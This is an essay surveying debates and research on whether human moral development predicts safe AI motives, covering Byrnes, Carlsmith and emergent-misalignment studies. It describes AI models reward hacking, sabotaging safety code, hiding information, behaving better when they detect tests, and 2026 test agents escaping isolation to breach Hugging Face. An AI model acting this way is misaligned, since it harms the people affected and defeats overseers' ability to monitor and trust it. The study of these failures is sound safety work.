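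One of the book's central arguments is that AIs trained by present methods would have motives too alien to be safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. The human case gives some evidence about whether trained minds turn out alien, but very little about whether an alien mind would be dangerous. People can safely follow a guide dog across a road even though it shares few human values, but a dog is also much weaker than an AI might be.

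### Who gets to call an outcome the default?

People argue about what would happen "by default" partly because whoever holds the default view can wait for the other side to produce evidence. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes tells an invented optimist that superintelligence would by default be a ruthless sociopath, willing to lie and steal when that helped it and indifferent to whether anyone lived. The optimist replies that nearly 100% of the minds anyone has met, human or language model, are nothing like this, and that Byrnes can't simply declare an unprecedented belief the default and leave others to disprove it.

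Byrnes agrees that his expectation is strange. He notes that a random object, such as a clod of dirt, is almost certainly not a ruthless sociopath. But nobody draws minds at random, so asking what a typical mind is like means little without saying how the mind came about. His argument for the expectation depends on how planning algorithms search for ways to reach a goal.

Byrnes and the optimist mean different things by "default". Byrnes means what would happen if nobody invented better techniques, which is a prediction and needs evidence. The optimist means what is normal among known minds. That is an observation, and it supports a prediction only if future AI resembles those minds. Neither meaning puts the burden of proof on the other side.

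Byrnes thinks language models behave decently because they learned by imitating people, and that their behaviour tells us little about a system that learns in another way. Both kinds of system are AI, but only in the sense that a frogfish and a human are both animals. When the optimist objects to his lack of evidence, Byrnes replies that there is no evidence of that type either way. This is a reasonable answer, but it means his near-certainty rests almost entirely on theory.

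Readers of the essay disputed the claim that nearly all humans pass. One guessed that between 10% and 90% of people in history had routinely shown a callous disregard for other people's lives. Byrnes answered with a hypothetical retired hospice nurse who is alone with her dying daughter during a blizzard, so nobody will ever know what she does. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her, and he predicted that more than 90% of such mothers would comfort her. The reader agreed about mothers but said many grown children decide not to look after their parents.

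Byrnes also pointed out that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath, and he agreed that an AI like that might still be callous and cruel to people. So the optimist's figure is of limited use even if it is accurate. A company about to release a very powerful AI needs to know whether the AI will treat everyone well, which is a much higher standard than being better than a sociopath.

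### Is an AI easier to shape than a child?

Pope and Belrose try to show that AI with caring values is likely, not just possible, by comparing how much control people have over children and over AI. Belrose notes that parents can neither see nor adjust the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. They can only set an example, reward and punish. She finds it striking that most people nevertheless become reasonably considerate of others. Engineers, by contrast, can read every weight in an artificial network and adjust them all by gradient descent. They can also choose its training data, reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly. If crude methods work fairly well on children, she argues, much more precise methods should work better on AI.

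Byrnes objects that parents deserve little credit for their children's kindness. He grants that they can ruin a child through starvation or isolation, but he thinks saying that parents shape children into kind adults is almost as absurd as saying that they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He attributes both traits to evolution. The twin studies of kindness partly support him.

Samin makes the same objection by imagining an alien child whose brain associates goodness with eating children or sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach it our language, but they would not necessarily stop it from wanting to eat children.

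Engineers, however, write the reward signal themselves, and Belrose argues that they may already be ahead of nature. The brain's reward signals are simple enough to fit in the genome, whereas engineers train AI with learned reward functions far too complex to fit there. Byrnes replies that a simple solution doesn't help people who don't know what it is. He guesses that a program for the innate drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines, which nobody has written.

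Byrnes adds that the learned reward functions come from adults' ratings of an AI's answers, so they capture adult preferences rather than the innate drives that produced those preferences. The innate drive behind laughter, for example, may be an odd combination of hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus that looks nothing like an adult's sense of humour. Adult preferences may be a good target, but Byrnes says that optimists who think so should argue for that directly, without appealing to innate drives. The human case would then contribute very little to their argument.

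Belrose herself calls the shaping of humans "highly imperfect" and says that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. The human record is therefore too poor to support an estimate as low as 1% by itself, so the estimate must also rely on engineers' extra control. Even with that control, the estimate may be too low. Byrnes thinks a takeover is likely even if controlling AI proves technically easy, because somebody may build a dangerous system through carelessness, ambition or curiosity. Evidence about how children develop can't show how likely that is.

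### Research, deployment and forecasting

A research programme needs only a working example to study, and the alignment proof can provide one. Byrnes, who is nearly certain of disaster on the present path, studies human social instincts for this reason. He calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof" that engineers can build a powerful AI that isn't ruthless, because producing a nice human might require a human body and a childhood among people at human speed. He still thinks a solution probably exists. The misalignment proof can also guide research, because a known failure gives testers something to look for.

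Deciding whether to deploy a system requires a failure rate measured in conditions like those it will face, and neither proof provides one. The only rate available from people, the rough share of adults with little concern for others, is higher than the 0.9% in the example, and it describes people with ordinary amounts of power. A pessimist can cite the misalignment proof and ask a company for its evidence without proving a rate, so to that extent the burden of proof is unequal. But the burden falls on whoever proposes the dangerous action. Someone who wants to impose a worldwide pause is also proposing an action that could end badly, and needs to estimate that risk.

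A forecast about AI needs a comparison class and a reason to think AI belongs in it. The human record is a reason for some hope if a forecaster groups people and AIs as minds that learn from reward, but a reason for fear if the forecaster groups them as products that no longer serve the purpose of the process that made them. Neither the hopeful argument nor the fearful one shows which grouping is right.

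## How much of the human case carries over to AI?

People are useful evidence about AI only if the two learn in similar ways. Most leading AI systems today are language models, which learn in stages. In pretraining, an artificial neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, with rewards from people who compare answers, from automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another language model that judges the answers.

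| Feature | People | Current AI systems | Does the difference make care more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate rewards | Many, probably including rewards for others' happiness and approval | Developers choose the rewards, which usually depend only on visible behaviour | Less likely |
| Imitation | People copy others when something makes them want to | Pretraining turns predictions of human text directly into behaviour | More likely, at least for caring behaviour |
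| Reinforcement learning | Rewards come from the whole of life, including friendship | Rewards come mostly from pleasing a judge or finishing a task | Less likely |
| Childhood dependence | Years of relying on a caregiver | None, though developers control most of the system's experience | Unknown, perhaps less likely |
| Rough equality of power | Few people can dominate everyone around them | People supervise the systems now, but might not be able to later | Less likely to last |
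| Norms and institutions | Reputation, law and police | Few that act on the AI itself | Little effect on care, but good conduct is less likely |

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible behavior and the state of the world. Almost all rewards in AI training are of this kind. They can punish a lie only when somebody notices it, so the system cannot tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid getting caught. He thinks Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts, including imagined disapproval.

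Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being, Omega, that offers him a new button every day. The first would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. The bargains get worse until a button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know. But an AI that breaks small rules in training without getting caught is rewarded each time, so the same gradual process would teach it to break bigger ones.

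Skade, in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, explains how training could teach a model something close to honesty instead of honesty itself. Suppose people reward a chatbot for answers that seem honest and helpful. The chatbot could learn to say what it believes or to say what the rater believes, and the two habits are about equally simple. If the rater is wrong about 10 questions in 100 and marks down any answer that contradicts their view, honesty is rewarded 90 times and agreement 100 times, so training strengthens agreement. Skade's example is a simplified system that learns its values from scratch. He grants that language models start by generalising from human reasoning, which probably does a lot to make them mostly nice, but he expects this to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

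### Motives borrowed from text

Imitation is the feature that most clearly favours AI. Byrnes points out that people can't learn by imitation the way a language model does. Predicting what someone will say involves hearing, and saying it involves moving the larynx, so a person needs a reason to copy. A language model's prediction becomes its output, so the model can pick up conduct that in people comes from Approval Reward, such as apologising or keeping a promise, without having that reward.

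According to the online essay *Alignment is proven tractable*, most thinking about AI risk before about 2022 assumed that nobody could convey their values or meaning to a computer. Language models can now grasp both to some extent, and the essay concludes that alignment has become tractable but isn't solved. That ability removes one obstacle, but a model could understand a value without holding it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest.

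Human text also contains human vices. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes links each kind of training signal to a typical kind of misbehaviour.

| Training signal | Typical misbehaviour | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human text to imitate | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
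| Human approval | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| An automatic check | Passing the check by any means, like a genie that grants wishes too literally | AI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Another model's approval | Trickery when the judge is easy to fool | Models that make poor work look successful |

Byrnes says that language models are not his main field and that he relies on other people's reports. As a rule of thumb, he expects more of any one training signal to produce more of the matching misbehaviour. A model trained with both automatic checks and judges may also guess which kind of test it faces and behave accordingly. If he is right, later training can erode the decency a model gets from imitation.

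One reader suggested going back to imitation and using only the best people as examples. Byrnes agreed that imitation has many safety advantages, but said that companies had mostly relied on it until mid-2024 and then added other training because the models were less capable than they wanted.

### Childhood, power and institutions

No AI has depended on a caregiver for years as a child does. The Romanian orphanage study suggests that such care matters a great deal for children. But children may be born ready to attach to someone, and nobody knows what a mind without that readiness would gain from a parent. Developers do have some advantages over parents. Byrnes notes that they could choose whose approval an AI finds rewarding, while parents can't stop their teenagers from admiring the wrong people. He also points out that many sociopaths grow up in loving families, so a good upbringing would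 not be enough.

He worries more that human good behavior may depend on rough equality of power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues both sides. As a pessimist, he says that he pictures getting caught when he is tempted to lie, but a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would catch. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into adoring it. As an optimist, he replies that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them. He also dreads getting caught in a lie that the listener wouldn't mind, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing openly. He thinks this is because he is protecting his image of himself as honest.

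Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they form in the right way. His example is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgment, stayed fairly sane and humble. One ruler who turned out well is weak evidence, especially because many others did not.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues instead emphasise the social norms and institutions that constrain people. They argue that these constraints make it more or less safe for people to delegate work to one another. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, lack these constraints. They also work too fast, on too large a scale and too opaquely for people to supervise them easily.

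Voudouris and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely a problem about people, because human judgment enters at every stage, from choosing the training data to overseeing the finished system. They list five weaknesses in that judgment:

- It is biased and changes with the context.
- People disagree about values.
- Supervisors have limited time and attention.
- They are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise.
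- They can't check work that is beyond their expertise.

*Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference paper, treats the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others.

If human decency depends mostly on institutions, the human case is mainly evidence about well-run societies and tells us less about minds than optimists suppose. It would also suggest a practical remedy, since governments and companies can build institutions without knowing how rewards produce care. But Byrnes doubts that institutions alone would be enough. He argues that they mostly work because the people in them take pride in following norms. If everyone were a potential thief, you couldn't trust the company that installed your burglar alarm. Cryptocurrency organisations have tried to operate on that assumption for about a decade, and he thinks they have achieved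 little outside their own networks.

### Byrnes's prediction

Byrnes's forecast depends on where an AI's abilities come from. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding actions that work. One way is to imitate skilled people, which he thinks accounts for nearly all of what language models can do. The other is to have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. In his view, this kind of search makes mild goals extreme. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make happiness as certain as possible, for example by drugging the human by force.

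Byrnes thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry with no outside help. To do the same, the AIs would need some way to select which new ideas to keep, and he argues that it would have to favor ideas that help achieve goals. Over the centuries this selection would dilute the human habits the AIs started with.

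In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes considers whether three kinds of future AI would have Approval Reward. If powerful AI grows out of language models, he does not know whether their approval-seeking behaviour will last. If it learns by reinforcement in the way he thinks brains do, it will lack Approval Reward unless programmers write it in, and nobody yet knows how. If it is an ideal maximiser of some goal, he can't see how Approval Reward would fit. He is therefore near-certain of ruthlessness mainly for kinds of AI that nobody has built.

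Readers challenged the step from invention to ruthlessness. One pointed out that people search for actions that achieve their goals and invent things, but social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. A language model that had learned something like those instincts by imitation might keep them as it learned to invent. Byrnes answered that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate how that person learns. This explains why he expects language models to fall short, but not why a model that overcame the limit would lose its human-like motives. For that he relies on the argument about dilution, which nobody has tested. Byrnes still defended the underlying claim in July 2026, in the essay *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

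### Do safe motives have to be human?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster because they think training will give an AI a strange, complicated mixture of drives that happened to earn reward, much as evolution gave humans drives that happened to spread genes. They argue that at least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, so the AI will always want a little more matter and energy. They also expect drives that looked harmless in training to generalise badly once the AI is powerful enough to take what it wants.

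Carlsmith disputes several of these steps. Like Pope, he thinks the comparison with evolution fails because an AI can have the relevant concepts in time, and he adds that language models learn concepts like honesty early in training. He also complains that pessimists treat the Bing chatbot's outbursts as evidence that alignment is hard but do not treat the rarity of such outbursts as evidence that it is easy. Even an AI with some desire for power might not try to seize it, because it might be content with what it is allowed to do, object to the methods required, or fear the consequences of failing.

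He mainly argues that an AI needs exactly the right values only if people intend to let it run the world. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and he wants the refusal to depend on the action itself. For example, an AI with a rule against lying would not lie even if one lie now would prevent five later. Such motives could be quite alien as long as they produced safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually met. Similarly, image classifiers fail on pictures that would never fool a person, but they are still reliable enough for many uses.

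If Carlsmith is right, engineers might not need to reproduce human care, and the alignment proof matters less than either side assumes. But people provide evidence about obedience too. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, most volunteers obeyed an order to hurt someone. An AI that follows instructions is only as safe as the instructions, unless it also refuses harmful ones. Carlsmith also argues that if an AI must earn money without breaking the law, the search for money will push it towards harmful schemes that the law doesn't cover. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than people, with alien drives, to turn down chances to gain power.

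### Bad habits that spread

Experiments on current models show how unpredictably character can generalise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The same code did not have this effect when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security. The model therefore seems to have learned what sort of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code. The schoolchildren who became tidier after their teachers called them tidy may have learned in a loosely similar way.

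Betley's result is real but far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 openly available models, collecting more than a million responses. Only two showed the effect consistently. With so few models, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. Larger models were more susceptible. Stopping the training earlier often prevented the problem, so they call it an avoidable side effect of training.

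Other narrow lessons can have the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work in which researchers trained models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and the models became broadly misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised one large model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty, and the rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The model's honesty score rose above its starting level, so restoring honesty did not fully correct its other misaligned behavior.

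Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests that the training partly brings out something already in the model, and fits Byrnes's view that the misbehaviour comes from imitating human vices.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how misalignment could arise in ordinary training, rather than from examples chosen to be bad. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for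 safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The simplest remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour. In both experiments, what a model learned from an act depended on whether the context made the act a betrayal.

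Hartshorne and May found that schoolchildren's cheating on one kind of test was a weak predictor of their honesty elsewhere. In some AI models, by contrast, learning one bad habit can change behavior almost everywhere. This makes AI character more fragile than human character, but if good habits spread as readily, developers could also improve it with little effort.

### Training good character

Some evidence suggests that good habits spread. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 11 personalities and fine-tuned three small open models to match them. These personalities held up better under hostile prompting than ones created by instructions alone, and the models' general abilities barely changed. But the method could instil a malevolent personality as well as a deeply caring one. The result is therefore evidence that developers can choose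 a model's character, which the human case does not show. It is not evidence that training naturally favours a good one.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 tests unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore resemble the obedience of Kochanska's toddlers who left the toys alone only while their mother was reminding them.

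### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

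Developers had been giving much more favourable assessments. In November 2025, Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 its most robustly aligned model to date. Some safety researchers had become more optimistic too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough. The next month David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

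The favourable assessments and the reports of incidents can both be accurate. A model may behave well in almost every conversation and still do something drastic when it has a hard task, powerful tools and little supervision, much as people who usually behave decently can do terrible things under pressure. Byrnes's explanation of the Hugging Face attack requires no alien drives, since wanting to pass a test is easy to understand. But he published it in August, after the attack, so it was not a prediction. On his account, the agents need not have hated anyone to harm the people whose systems they broke into.

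### Copying the human mechanism

A few researchers have tried to build something like human empathy into AI. The most concrete attempt is *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), which starts from the idea that empathic brains represent self and others in overlapping ways. The researchers gave three language models pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and used gradient descent to make the two prompts produce more similar internal activity.

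In the main test, a burglar asks the model which room contains its more expensive possession, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the wrong room. The researchers tested each trained model on 250 variations.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion weights | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion weights | 100% | 2.7% |

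The self-other overlap experiment shows that a small change to how a model represents itself and others can make it much less deceptive in a simple story. It does not show that the model cares about anyone, since most kind people would lie to the burglar in the story, and a model could tell him the truth without caring about the victim. Byrnes's objection to Millidge's account of empathy may also apply here, because a model that keeps learning might correct the overlap. The experiment did not test whether the overlap would survive long training on other tasks.

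Byrnes wants researchers to design social rewards directly. He calls human social instincts an existence proof that some reward functions do not produce ruthless agents, but in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he says that nobody has a good solution yet. According to his notes of July 2026, an AI would need concepts of human feelings that the reward function can identify, and it would have to use them when it thinks about people. Those thoughts would then have to trigger something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Engineers could supply part of this with existing detectors for speech and faces, but reading feelings from inside the system is harder, and he has no complete model of human emotions.

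Byrnes also describes how these rewards could go wrong. An AI whose detectors were too narrow might ignore people's suffering, while one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy Reward alone might lead it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would produce great pleasure. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI take pride in respecting what people want. Byrnes argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward must be enough to matter without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know what that strength is.

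Using approval as a reward can also go wrong. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay pointed out that people find it hard to fool others for long or to edit their own minds, whereas a powerful AI might do either to get its reward. Byrnes also worries that an AI rewarded by one person's approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would prefer to start with a strong dislike of confusion, which he thinks led to his own scruples about honesty, and hope that it grows into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He calls this his favourite plan and expects it to fail. He has not tested these proposals because they are for a brain-like AI that does not yet exist.
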